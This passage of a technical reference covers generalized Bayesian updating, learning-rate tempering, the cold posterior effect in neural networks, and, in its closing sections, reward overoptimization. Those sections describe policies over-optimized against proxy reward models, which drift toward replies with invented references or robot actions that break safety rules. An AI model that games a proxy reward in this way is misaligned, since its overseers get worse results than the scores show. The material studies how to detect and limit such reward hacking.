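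A nonnegative loss that fails the test can still be given a formal likelihood. Grünwald and van Ommen turned their modified hypotheses into a legitimate model by adding an outcome that never occurs, and the same method works here. For any density a(x), each observation gets probability density a(x) exp(−η l(θ, x)), and the remaining probability goes to "nothing recorded". Ordinary conditioning on the recorded data then produces the generalized posterior. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which keeps the set of possible observations fixed. But a formal likelihood isn't enough to make the result a belief posterior in any useful sense, because someone also has to accept the joint model.

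This distinction matters for comparing models. In ordinary Bayes, the posterior's normalizing constant is the marginal likelihood, and the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, measures the evidence for one over the other. Adding a data-only term to a loss leaves the generalized posterior unchanged but can multiply its normalizing constant by any positive number. McAlinn and Takanashi therefore recommend comparing models by their predictions. The "general Bayes factor" that Bissiri and colleagues computed for each genetic marker partly avoids this problem. It uses the same loss for both hypotheses, so a data-only term cancels, but it still depends on η.

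### Why the penalty is KL

If a generalized posterior is a choice, its exponential form needs a different justification. McAlinn and Takanashi assume that the decision maker picks the distribution q that minimizes expected loss plus (1/η) D(q‖π), where D penalizes departures from the default distribution π. When D is the KL divergence, the generalized posterior minimizes this objective. To explain why the penalty should be KL, they restrict D to the f-divergences, which have the form Σ π(θ) φ(q(θ)/π(θ)) for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. KL has φ(t) = t log t.

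McAlinn and Takanashi's axioms require a complete and consistent ranking of the possible q, a preference for lower expected loss when all else is equal, the batch condition, and separability. Separability applies when a problem splits into independent parts, each with its own default, and the losses of the parts add. The best q must then split in the same way, and the ranking within one part must not depend on the others. They deduce that the penalties of the parts must also add, and state that KL is the only f-divergence with this property, up to scale.

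That last step is wrong as stated, because additivity alone also allows reverse KL and any mixture of it with KL. *A Complete Characterization of Tensorizable f-divergences* (Cruz, Calmon and Yu, 2026) identifies every f-divergence whose value on a combination of independent parts depends only on its values on the parts. These are the power divergences, whose combination rule contains a product term, and the weighted sums of KL(q‖π) and the reverse KL(π‖q), whose values add across the parts.

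The conclusion still holds because the axioms require more than additivity. Take two options with equal default weights, losses of 0 and 1, and η = 1. With the reverse KL penalty, two successive updates on these losses give the better option a weight of 0.84, while one update on the doubled losses gives it 0.81. With KL, both methods give 0.88. Reverse KL also violates separability. For two independent copies of the problem, solving each copy separately gives the pair of better options a weight of 0.50, but solving them together gives it 0.55. Bissiri and colleagues had used the batch condition to single out KL from the same broad class of penalties.

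These arguments are weaker when a problem doesn't split into independent parts. McAlinn and Takanashi mention rankings, networks, dependent time series and problems with global constraints, where it isn't reasonable to require separability and another penalty may work better.

### Why expected utility leaves no spread

A decision maker who follows standard expected-utility theory would never choose a spread-out q, except to break ties between equally good options. Under the theory's independence axiom, if q is better than r, then mixing each with the same third option in the same proportions doesn't reverse the preference. Together with completeness, transitivity and continuity, this axiom implies that the value of q is a weighted average of the values of its options. An average can't exceed its largest member, so putting all the weight on the best option is always optimal.

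In the hospital example, choosing three minutes gives a total loss of 32, and any weight on another value raises the expected loss. The spread in the table comes entirely from the KL penalty, which is not linear in q. At η = 1, the costs are:

| Choice | Expected loss above 32 | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (the default) | 1.60 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Generalized posterior | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
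| Three minutes for certain | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

McAlinn and Takanashi conclude that a generalized posterior with any real spread requires nonlinear preferences over randomized rules, unless it is a belief posterior. The spread of a belief posterior doesn't need to be justified by preferences, because it describes uncertainty and nobody chose it. A Bayesian can be unsure about the median and still report a single number for it. For a decision posterior, someone has to explain why departing from the default should be penalized. McAlinn and Takanashi assume that there is a penalty and derive its form.

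### Belief or choice

Bissiri and colleagues call their posterior a valid representation of subjective uncertainty about the target, and reject the idea that it is only a choice rule or an approximation. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (Jewson, Smith and Holmes, 2018) adds that anyone who uses this posterior must be willing to offer bets at the odds it implies.

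The case for the belief reading is strongest when the target is a real quantity and a full model can't feasibly be specified. Bissiri and Walker give the example of a bookmaker who has set odds for a horse race when it starts to rain. To update the odds by Bayes' rule, the bookmaker needs the probability of rain given that each horse wins, which the bookmaker never considered. But the bookmaker may be able to judge how much the rain hurts each horse and express this as a loss.

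However, the argument for treating the result as belief has a gap. Bissiri and colleagues prefer one distribution to another, as a representation of beliefs, if its average expected loss under the true distribution is lower. By that standard the best distribution puts all its probability on the target, so the standard doesn't justify any particular amount of doubt. Depending on η, the hospital's odds on three minutes against two could be 2.7 to 1 or 7.4 to 1, and the conditions on the update give no reason to bet at one rather than the other.

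McAlinn and Takanashi also point out that the batch condition is weaker than the consistency behind ordinary Bayes, which requires choices made after learning something to match the plans made beforehand. Planning requires probabilities for what the data might be, and a loss function doesn't provide them. Someone with a prior over whole distributions of waiting times could update it by Bayes' rule and derive beliefs about the median, which would generally differ from the generalized posterior.

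The decision reading is therefore the safer default, because it is a weaker claim and applies to any loss. A statistician can still use the spread as a measure of uncertainty after calibrating η so that the intervals contain the target at about their nominal rate. The calibration then justifies that use, and the coherence argument adds little.

### Losses that move the target

Loss-based updating also allows a repair for misspecification that works differently from tempering. The negative log-likelihood grows without limit as the model's probability for an observation approaches zero, so a few extreme observations can determine the pseudo-true parameter. Jewson and colleagues simulated 1,000 points, drawing each with 99% probability from a standard normal distribution and otherwise from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. With or without tempering at a fixed η, the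 pseudo-true normal distribution for this mixture has a standard deviation of 1.22, although about 99% of the data come from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

A robust loss keeps the model but measures its distance from the data with a divergence other than KL. For a model density f_θ, the density power loss is

l(θ, x) = −(1/a) f_θ(x)^a + (1/(1 + a)) ∫ f_θ(y)^(1+a) dy

where a is a positive constant. As a approaches zero, it becomes the negative log-likelihood plus a constant. Under a standard normal model, an observation at 10 has a negative log-likelihood 50 units higher than an observation at 0. With a = 0.5, the difference in density power loss is 1.26, and no observation, however extreme, can exceed it. In the simulation, the posterior based on this loss appeared to fit the main 99% of the data correctly, while the standard posterior fitted them worse in order to accommodate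 the rest.

If the model is correct, the true parameter minimizes all these divergences, but their minimizers can differ if the model is wrong, so choosing a robust loss means deciding which errors matter. One reason to prefer a robust loss is that, if utilities lie between 0 and 1, acting on a model whose probabilities are all within ε of the truth loses at most 2ε in expected utility. KL can be very large for such a model if it is wrong about rare events. Those events may matter most to someone who sets odds or insures against disasters, and Jewson and colleagues recommend KL when the tails are important. We can't tell from the data whether the unusual 1% of observations are errors to ignore or events to prepare for.

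No learning rate could fix the wrong logistic curve in Wu and Martin's test, but updating on a loss instead of a likelihood can help. Jewson notes that Syring and Martin estimated the same kind of quantity, the smallest improvement that matters to patients, using a loss that doesn't require a model of the curve.

Robust losses use the data less efficiently when the model is right. In high dimensions, where every observation may have a low density, a badly chosen value of a can make the update ignore most of the data. Some other divergences, such as the Hellinger distance, require an estimate of the data's density. An estimate from half the sample differs from one from the whole sample, so the update no longer satisfies the batch condition from which Bissiri and colleagues derived the exponential form.

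Choosing a robust loss doesn't determine the learning rate η either. Jewson and colleagues set it to 1, arguing that a standard divergence has a natural scale. But they also observe that one of the alpha-divergences, another standard family, equals four times the Hellinger divergence. The same parameter value minimizes both, yet at η = 1 their posterior variances differ by a factor of about four in large samples. Jewson's later review treats the scale as something to calibrate, which seems right.

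## Cold posteriors in deep learning

The regression examples so far needed a learning rate below 1. In experiments, however, neural networks often predict better when the posterior is sharper than the one Bayes' rule gives.

A neural network computes its predictions using many adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to find one good setting of the weights, repeatedly changing them to lower the loss on small batches of data. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over the weights and averages the predictions of many settings drawn from the posterior.

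### Better predictions from a sharper posterior

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, studied two standard networks. One was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The other was a text network that judges whether a film review from the IMDB website is positive or negative. They gave every weight a standard normal prior and sampled from the cold posterior

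[ prior × likelihood ]^(1/T)

at many temperatures T. Bayes' rule is T = 1. At T = 0.1, each observation counts as if it had occurred ten times, so cooling deliberately repeats the clerk's mistake.

To draw the samples, they simulated a process that moves the weights towards higher posterior probability while adding random noise with variance proportional to T. Without the noise and a few refinements, the procedure is ordinary SGD with momentum. For the image network, they ran it for 1,500 passes through the data. After a warm-up, they reduced the step size almost to zero at the end of every 50 passes and saved the network, which gave 27 networks to average.

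At T = 1, the average of these networks predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD. Accuracy and log-loss improved greatly once T fell below 0.1, and the benefit lasted down to T = 0.0001, where the average beat the single SGD network. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering T also brought the predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

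Wenzel and colleagues call this the cold posterior effect. They also found that several earlier papers had used temperatures far below 1, in at least one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at T = 1.

### Cooling and tempering

Cooling, unlike tempering, also raises the prior to a power, which only rescales the variance of a Gaussian prior. The power 1/T turns exp(−θ²/(2v)) into exp(−θ²/(2vT)), so a variance of v becomes vT. Therefore

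cold posterior at temperature T with prior variance v = tempered posterior at η = 1/T with prior variance vT

Suppose four observations with variance 1 have an average of 1, and the prior for their mean is standard normal.

| Posterior | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Cold, T = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.020 |
| Tempered, η = 10 | 0.98 | 0.024 |
| Tempered, η = 10, prior variance 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.020 |

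Cooling narrows the posterior without moving its peak. Tempering with η above 1 also moves the peak towards the weights that best fit the data, because the prior keeps its original strength. As T approaches zero, the cold posterior concentrates on the weights with the highest posterior density, not the highest likelihood.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that the two methods are equivalent in practice if the researcher also searches over enough prior variances. With a fixed prior variance, the methods can give different results.

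Researchers who use variational inference usually temper only the likelihood. They approximate the posterior with a simpler distribution, which they fit by minimizing the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. This distribution is often mean-field, meaning it treats the weights as independent. Wenzel and colleagues list papers that multiply the divergence by factors between 1/2 and 1/100,000, which correspond to learning rates between 2 and 100,000 by the derivation at the start of this reference. The fitted distribution then approximates the tempered posterior as well as its simple form allows.

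### Was the sampling accurate?

Poor samples could make a good posterior look bad. To test their sampler, Wenzel and colleagues generated artificial data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 had to be best on average. T = 1 did best with their sampler and also with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower method that corrects its simulation errors by rejecting some proposed moves. They also estimated that with infinitely many samples, the image network's log-loss at T = 1 would be 0.341, still worse than at low temperatures. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect either.

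Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full-sized networks, using the whole data set at every step and 512 specialized processors. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the averaged predictions had higher accuracy and lower log-loss than a single SGD network, and also beat an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. On the film reviews, T = 1 did better on both measures than any other temperature they tried, from 0.03 to 10.

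When Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code with its default settings, accuracy on film reviews at T = 1 was 85.5% instead of the reported 81%, so sampling error may explain part of the original result. They reproduced the cold posterior effect on images with the same code, which suggested a different cause there.

### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues trained their image models with data augmentation, that is, on randomly flipped and cropped versions of each picture. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs did not use augmentation, so Izmailov and colleagues ran the original code with and without it, using two methods of normalizing the signals inside the network.

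| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log-loss, T = 1 | Log-loss, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling improved results when the data were augmented and worsened them otherwise, regardless of normalization. A plausible reason is that augmentation leads to undercounting, the opposite of the clerk's double counting. Flipped and cropped pictures add some information, since they show which changes leave an object's class the same, but the likelihood still counts each original picture only once. An exponent above 1 can make up for this.

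Noci and colleagues note that the augmented versions of a picture are not independent of each other, so the right exponent isn't simply the number of versions. How the versions are counted also can't fully explain the cold posterior effect. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (Pitas and Arbel, 2022) cites work by Nabarro and colleagues, who built augmentation into a proper likelihood and still found the effect.

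The benefit of cooling also depends on whether the augmented images are realistic. In *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Zhang (2024) trained a small network on handwritten digits. With ordinary augmentation, raising η slightly above 1 lowered the average test loss of individual networks sampled from the posterior. When the augmentation scrambled the pixels, raising η increased this loss.

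### Curated labels and overstated noise

Benchmark data sets contain unusually clear examples because their makers discard ambiguous ones. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison proposed this curation as a cause of the cold posterior effect. In the model, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If each person gives label y with probability p(y), all S agree on it with probability p(y)^S, so the likelihood needs an exponent of about S. An exact treatment would also have to account for the discarded images.

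Suppose three people independently label an unclear photograph, each choosing "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3. All three choose "cat" with probability 0.343 and "dog" with probability 0.027. If a dataset keeps the photograph only when all three agree, its label in the dataset is "cat" 93% of the time. A likelihood that still gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 overstates the noise in the labels, and cubing the likelihood corrects this.

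Noci and colleagues tested this explanation by first training without augmentation on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Both sets are curated, yet T = 1 was close to optimal, so their ordinary curation wasn't enough to cause a cold posterior effect. They then simulated stricter curation by sampling several labels for each image from a trained network's predicted probabilities and keeping only the images whose labels all agreed. This produced no cold posterior effect when they curated only the training images, but it did when they also curated the test images, presumably because confident predictions then scored better.

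A model can assume too much noise even when its data haven't been curated. Adlam and colleagues, whose work Noci and colleagues summarize, found a cold posterior effect in Gaussian process regression when the assumed noise was too large. The posterior in that model has an exact formula, so sampling error can't explain the effect. Zhang changed the likelihood of an image classifier so that the same network outputs gave more confident probabilities, and raising η then helped less.

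### The prior

A standard normal prior on each weight implies odd beliefs about images. When Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from this prior, each one assigned most of the CIFAR-10 pictures to the same few classes. Making the prior wider or narrower didn't remove the effect. Fortuin and colleagues later tried heavy-tailed priors, which allow more very large weights. According to Noci and colleagues, these priors reduced the effect and improved predictions in fully connected networks, but the gains were smaller in convolutional networks, the type normally used for images.

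Noci and colleagues varied the influence of the prior by training on random subsets of SVHN containing between 4,096 and 32,768 images. The cold posterior effect appeared without augmentation and was strongest in the smallest subsets, where the prior matters most. Aitchison's theory instead predicts the same best temperature at every sample size.

They take this as strong evidence against the prior, but the test doesn't show that the prior is the cause. The exponent tends to matter less in large samples whatever is wrong with the model. McLatchie and colleagues proved this for regular models. An overstated noise variance, for example, would also do the most damage in a small sample.

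It is also unclear how cooling would repair a bad prior, since it leaves the balance between prior and likelihood unchanged. The harm may come from the prior's spread. Izmailov and colleagues found that for most weights the posterior was about as wide as the prior. Cooling removes most of this spread and keeps the networks near a peak of the posterior, where ordinary training also ends up. In a small example from Noci and colleagues, the best boundary between two groups of points was a straight line, and the cold posterior gave a simpler boundary than the standard posterior did.

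Noci and colleagues conclude that simulated curation, augmentation and a bad prior can each produce the cold posterior effect on its own, so they don't expect a single fix. Their evidence is stronger for curation and augmentation, because they changed those suspected causes directly.

T = 1 isn't always the best temperature, even with accurate sampling and a clean likelihood. When Izmailov and colleagues added heavy random noise only to the test images of handwritten digits, the accuracy of the standard posterior fell much faster than that of an SGD network. Lowering T to 0.001 closed the gap. The best temperature therefore depended on the data they tested the network on as well as on how they trained it.

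### Underfitting

Zhang gives a more general account, based on joint work with Wu, Ortega and Masegosa, in which misspecification calls for η above 1 only if the standard posterior underfits. The argument concerns tempering of the likelihood alone. Under the tempered posterior, the rate at which the expected training loss changes with η is

−Var[ log-likelihood of the training data ]

where the variance is over the posterior. This is never positive, so a larger η always fits the training data at least as well. If it also lowers the test loss, then some other distribution over the weights beats the standard posterior on both losses. Zhang's definition of underfitting is exactly that.

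The conclusion therefore follows almost directly from the definition, but it is still useful because it separates faults that make a model fit too loosely from those that make it fit too closely. Zhang shows both kinds of fault in Bayesian linear regression, where the posterior is exact. Raising η above 1 reduced the test loss when the assumed noise variance was too large, but an η below 1 was better when the variance was too small and the model overfitted.

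The image experiments fit this account too. A very narrow prior left a high training loss and produced a strong effect, and a wider prior or a larger network weakened it. Wenzel and colleagues had instead found that larger networks strengthened the effect, but they also cooled the prior. The rate of change is then minus the covariance between the log-likelihood and the sum of log-likelihood and log-prior, which can have either sign, so the underfitting argument doesn't cover that case.

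### Cold posteriors as ordinary posteriors

Zhang also argues that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different model. In classification, let c(x, θ) be the sum of p(y | x, θ)^η over the possible labels y. Then

p(y | x, θ)^η = [ p(y | x, θ)^η / c(x, θ) ] × c(x, θ)

The bracketed term is a proper likelihood because it sums to one over the labels. The remaining factors c(x, θ), one for each training input, become part of the prior.

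With η = 2, a hypothesis that gives two labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets new probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06, and c is 0.68. For a hypothesis that gives both labels 0.5, c is 0.5. The new prior therefore favours hypotheses that make confident predictions on the training inputs, whether or not those predictions are correct. In a regression with a fixed noise variance σ², c is the same for every hypothesis, so the prior does not change, and the noise variance becomes σ²/η.

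This explains how a larger η can correct a model that overstates noise, but it doesn't make cooling ordinary Bayesian practice. The new prior changes whenever someone adds an input, even an unlabeled one, and it need not represent anyone's beliefs. Under McAlinn and Takanashi's test, which keeps the prior fixed, such a classifier's tempered posterior would generally not be an ordinary posterior. The experiments also predict new labels with the original likelihood, whereas someone who accepted the new model would use the sharpened one. So the equivalence holds for the distribution of the weights but not for the predictions.

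### Reinforcement learning and generative models

Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found the cold posterior effect in deep Q-learning, where too sharp a posterior should be especially harmful. In this method, a network estimates the total future reward of each action. The Bayesian version can explore by drawing a network from the posterior and acting on its estimates, so an agent that underestimates its uncertainty may never try the best action.

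Lower temperatures gave better results on simplified Atari games, even on the one used to tune the other settings at T = 1. On Deep Sea, a task designed to test exploration, an ensemble of networks trained at T = 0 also beat the posterior. The experiments used no data augmentation, so augmentation can't be the cause here.

They found evidence against both the prior and the likelihood. The weights of trained networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian prior allows, and the prediction errors didn't follow the normal distribution that the likelihood assumed. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed Laplace prior improved performance, and a prior learned from other tasks improved it further. These improvements make it more credible that the Gaussian prior caused the cold posterior effect, but they don't show that it did.

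Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, extend the question to generative models. Their model is simple enough to solve when the data have very many dimensions. It predicts that raising the whole posterior to a power other than 1 can improve an average over models drawn from it, and they found the same behaviour in standard generative models.

The solution also shows that the exponent can determine whether the model learns a pattern at all. Let c be the strength of the main pattern in a small training set and γ the strength of the penalty on large weights, which acts as a Gaussian prior. If γ is greater than c², the weights pick up the pattern only when the exponent exceeds γ/c². The model therefore doesn't learn the pattern under Bayes' rule, where the exponent is 1, but does under a cold enough posterior, although in this regime the generated samples remain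 almost random either way.

### Which way the exponent should move

For a small sample and a wrong model, there is no general reason for η = 1 to predict best. Pitas and Arbel make this point with a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about test loss that holds with high probability over random training sets. For any distribution q over the weights, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ training loss + [ KL(q‖prior) + log(1/δ) + Ψ(η) ] / (ηn)

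where both losses are averages over q. Ψ(η) measures how far training losses can fall below test losses by chance. For a given η, the tempered posterior minimizes the right-hand side. Raising η makes the KL term cheaper but increases Ψ(η)/η, so the best value can lie on either side of 1. In three regression problems and one image problem, the bound followed the test loss closely as η varied. Computing it exactly requires the true distribution, so it explains the effect better than it selects an exponent.

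We can find the best exponent exactly in a simple model. Suppose n observations have an unknown mean. The model assumes noise variance σ² and a normal prior with mean zero and variance v. In reality, the noise variance is s² and the unknown mean comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance w. The tempered posterior mean is the sample average multiplied by

nηv / (nηv + σ²)

The multiplier with the lowest expected squared error is nw/(nw + s²). The two are equal when

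η = (σ²/s²) × (w/v)

| What the model gets wrong | Best η |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Noise variance four times too large | 4 |
| Noise variance four times too small | 1/4 |
| Prior variance four times too small | 4 |
| Prior variance four times too large | 1/4 |
| Noise and prior variance both four times too large | 1 |

The best exponent rises continuously from below 1 to above 1 as the assumed noise grows. In the last row, the model is wrong in two ways but still needs no correction. These values are for squared error when only the likelihood is tempered. Cooling the whole posterior would leave its mean, and so the squared error, unchanged.

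Misspecification alone therefore doesn't determine whether η should be above or below 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression model understated the noise at the points that carried information about the weights, which called for a value below 1. Image classifiers can overstate the noise in curated labels or undercount the information in augmented images, and both faults call for a value above 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's grid for SafeBayes stopped at η = 1, so the method could not have selected a sharper posterior. When the fault is unknown, a search over η should include values on both sides of 1.

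## What happens to true reward as optimization of a proxy is softened

Rewards have no fixed scale, so the most direct way to judge a value of λ is by the true reward it produces. Suppose the three replies have the same proxy rewards as before, 0, 2 and 5, but the reply with invented references does more harm, so its true reward is −3 instead of −1.

| λ | Adequate reply | Better reply | Invented references | Mean true reward |
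|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.49 | −1.02 |

Mean true reward peaks near λ = 0.24, and above about 0.41 the policy does worse than the reference. When the invented references have a true reward of −1, the peak is near 0.52. The proxy rewards are the same in both cases, so nobody could find the best λ from them alone.

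Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, a study of robots that plan with learned rewards, derive the slope of this curve. As λ rises, the probability of each output x grows at the rate p(x) × (proxy reward of x − mean proxy reward). Multiplying by the true reward and adding up over outputs gives

d/dλ (mean true reward) = Cov(proxy reward, true reward)

where the covariance is under the tilted policy at that λ. In the example it is 0.18 at λ = 0 and −0.75 at λ = 0.5. If the two rewards correlate positively under the reference policy, a little optimization is sure to help, but the correlation gives no indication of how much is too much.

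### Overoptimization curves

Collecting enough human judgments to draw such a curve for a real language model is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the true reward and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

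With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: d × (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall, and the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b and a higher peak.

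Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier, but at any given divergence the score was the same as without a penalty. In this experiment, lowering λ was equivalent to stopping training early, though they caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that fine-tune directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold scores.

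Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They tested both tilted policies and best-of-n by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers to each of 128 prompts. As the number M of training comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward rose roughly as √(log M) for both methods. This formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peaks, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

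### How many turning points?

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem about the shape of these curves. Its main assumption is that more optimization always raises the odds of a higher-scoring output against a lower-scoring one, as it does for tilted policies and best-of-n sampling. The true reward must also be bounded. The theorem concludes that mean true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, which leaves four regimes:

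| With a little optimization | With much more | Name |
|---|---|---|
| true reward rises | keeps rising | monotonic improvement |
| true reward rises | falls | reward hacking |
| true reward falls | rises | reward grokking |
| true reward falls | keeps falling | immediate decline |

Softening can be the wrong response in the grokking regime. Suppose the reply with a proxy reward of 2 is confidently wrong and has a true reward of −3, while the reply with a proxy reward of 5 is excellent and has a true reward of 2. The mean true reward is then −0.25 at λ = 0, −0.39 at λ = 0.5 and 0.32 at λ = 1. A developer who tried only small values of λ would conclude that the proxy was useless.

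The theorem is too strong as stated. If the original example includes a fourth reply with a proxy reward of 10, a true reward of 5 and a reference probability of one in a million, mean true reward has two turning points. As λ increases, it rises to 0.18, falls to about −1.68 near λ = 1.35, and then climbs towards 5. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with the strength of optimization.

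A weaker version holds for tilted policies and best-of-n sampling. If true reward rises and then falls only once as proxy reward increases, mean true reward has at most one turning point, a peak, as optimization gets stronger. This condition probably holds for many reward models, which are accurate for ordinary outputs but overrate some extreme ones.

### Best-of-n, soft best-of-n and HedgeTune

Sampling exactly from a tilted language model would require adding up weights over every possible text, so practical methods work with a batch of candidates instead.

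Best-of-n has one setting, the number of candidates n. In the three-reply example, it picks the invented references with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ and the adequate reply with probability 0.9ⁿ. Mean true reward peaks at 0.89 when n = 15, about five times the tilted policy's best value, and falls to −1.17 at n = 100. Like a quantilizer, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the scores, so it makes no difference how far the proxy overrates the worst reply. The choice of method can therefore matter more than the amount of softening.

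Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward). At λ = 0 it samples from the reference policy, and as λ goes to infinity it becomes best-of-n. For a fixed λ, it approaches the tilted policy as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues add a variant, best-of-Poisson, that draws the number of candidates at random and has only one parameter to set. If the proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson from the reference policy is at most 0.007 higher than that of the tilted policy with the same mean proxy reward.

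Their HedgeTune algorithm chooses the setting for any of these methods:

1. Collect a sample of outputs from the reference policy, with the proxy reward and the true reward of each.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its percentile in the sample.
3. For a given n or λ, reweight the sample as the selection method would, and estimate the slope of the mean true reward. For soft best-of-n, this is the covariance between true reward and percentile.
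4. Search for the setting at which the slope is zero.

HedgeTune is a counterpart to SafeBayes, but it needs true-reward labels, whereas SafeBayes needs only the data. HedgeTune looks for the setting where the slope of the true-reward curve is zero. The slope is also zero at the bottom of a grokking curve, so a user should check that the setting it finds is a peak.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses that Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, generated for one summarization prompt. They defined the true reward to equal the proxy except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the two rewards disagreed on only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n once n reached about 50.

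A more realistic test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs, some with 25% of the labels wrong. A larger reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward for 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When best-of-n overoptimized, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak true reward and stayed there as n grew. For some proxies, optimization lowered the true reward from the start, and the best λ was 0.

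### When a softer choice has a better guarantee

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, compare the two methods by their regret, the shortfall in true reward from always choosing the best possible output. Let P be the reference probability of the outputs with the highest proxy reward, and Q that of the outputs with the highest true reward. With unlimited candidates, the regret of soft best-of-n is at most

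√ε × (1/√P + 1/√Q) + (1/λ) log(1/Q)

Here ε measures the proxy's error and grows with λ, from the mean squared error at λ = 0 to the largest squared error as λ goes to infinity. The last term is the loss from choosing randomly, and it vanishes for best-of-n. Softening therefore gives the better bound when the proxy's worst error is much larger than its typical error, provided the best outputs aren't too rare under the reference policy.

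A lower upper bound on regret doesn't prove that the actual regret is lower. In the three-reply example, the bounds are about 100 for λ = 0.25 and 107 for best-of-n, although the actual regret can't exceed 5. In an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and another model as judge, Aminian and colleagues found that best-of-n got worse at large n with a weak reward model, and that softening reduced the loss.

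### Calibrating a pool of models

Wang and colleagues calibrate the exponents on both the reward and the reference model, and allow negative values. They tested this on multiple-choice questions about images, using an artificial proxy that favoured the correct answer at a fixed rate. The reference model alone answered 63.4% correctly. When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best reward exponent, λ, was negative, because such a proxy tends to favour wrong answers. If λ can't be negative and the reference keeps its exponent of 1, the method is essentially HedgeTune, which sets λ to 0 in this range and so discards the proxy's information.

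They also pooled four language models to solve school mathematics problems, with one model writing the candidate answers and all four scoring them. Qwen2-1.5B alone was right 44.1% of the time. When it wrote the candidates, the best version of best-of-n reached 63.2%, random draws with the calibrated weights reached 64.2%, and taking the top-scoring candidate under those weights reached 66.0%. Taking the top candidate also beat random draws when each of the other three models wrote the candidates. Once calibration had improved the score, optimizing it softly had no benefit.

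### Robots choosing among candidate actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 movements, and a simulator scored them for progress and safety. The researchers introduced errors into this simulator and measured how often the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule, across 60 simulated tasks.

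| Simulator error | One candidate | Top of 75 | Best soft choice from 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

The best soft choices used λ = 16, 8 and 2 respectively, measured relative to the typical spread of the candidates' scores. Selection at λ = 16 is not very soft, since a candidate scoring a fifth of that spread below the top candidate is about 25 times less likely to be chosen. At λ = 0.5, most of the gain disappeared.

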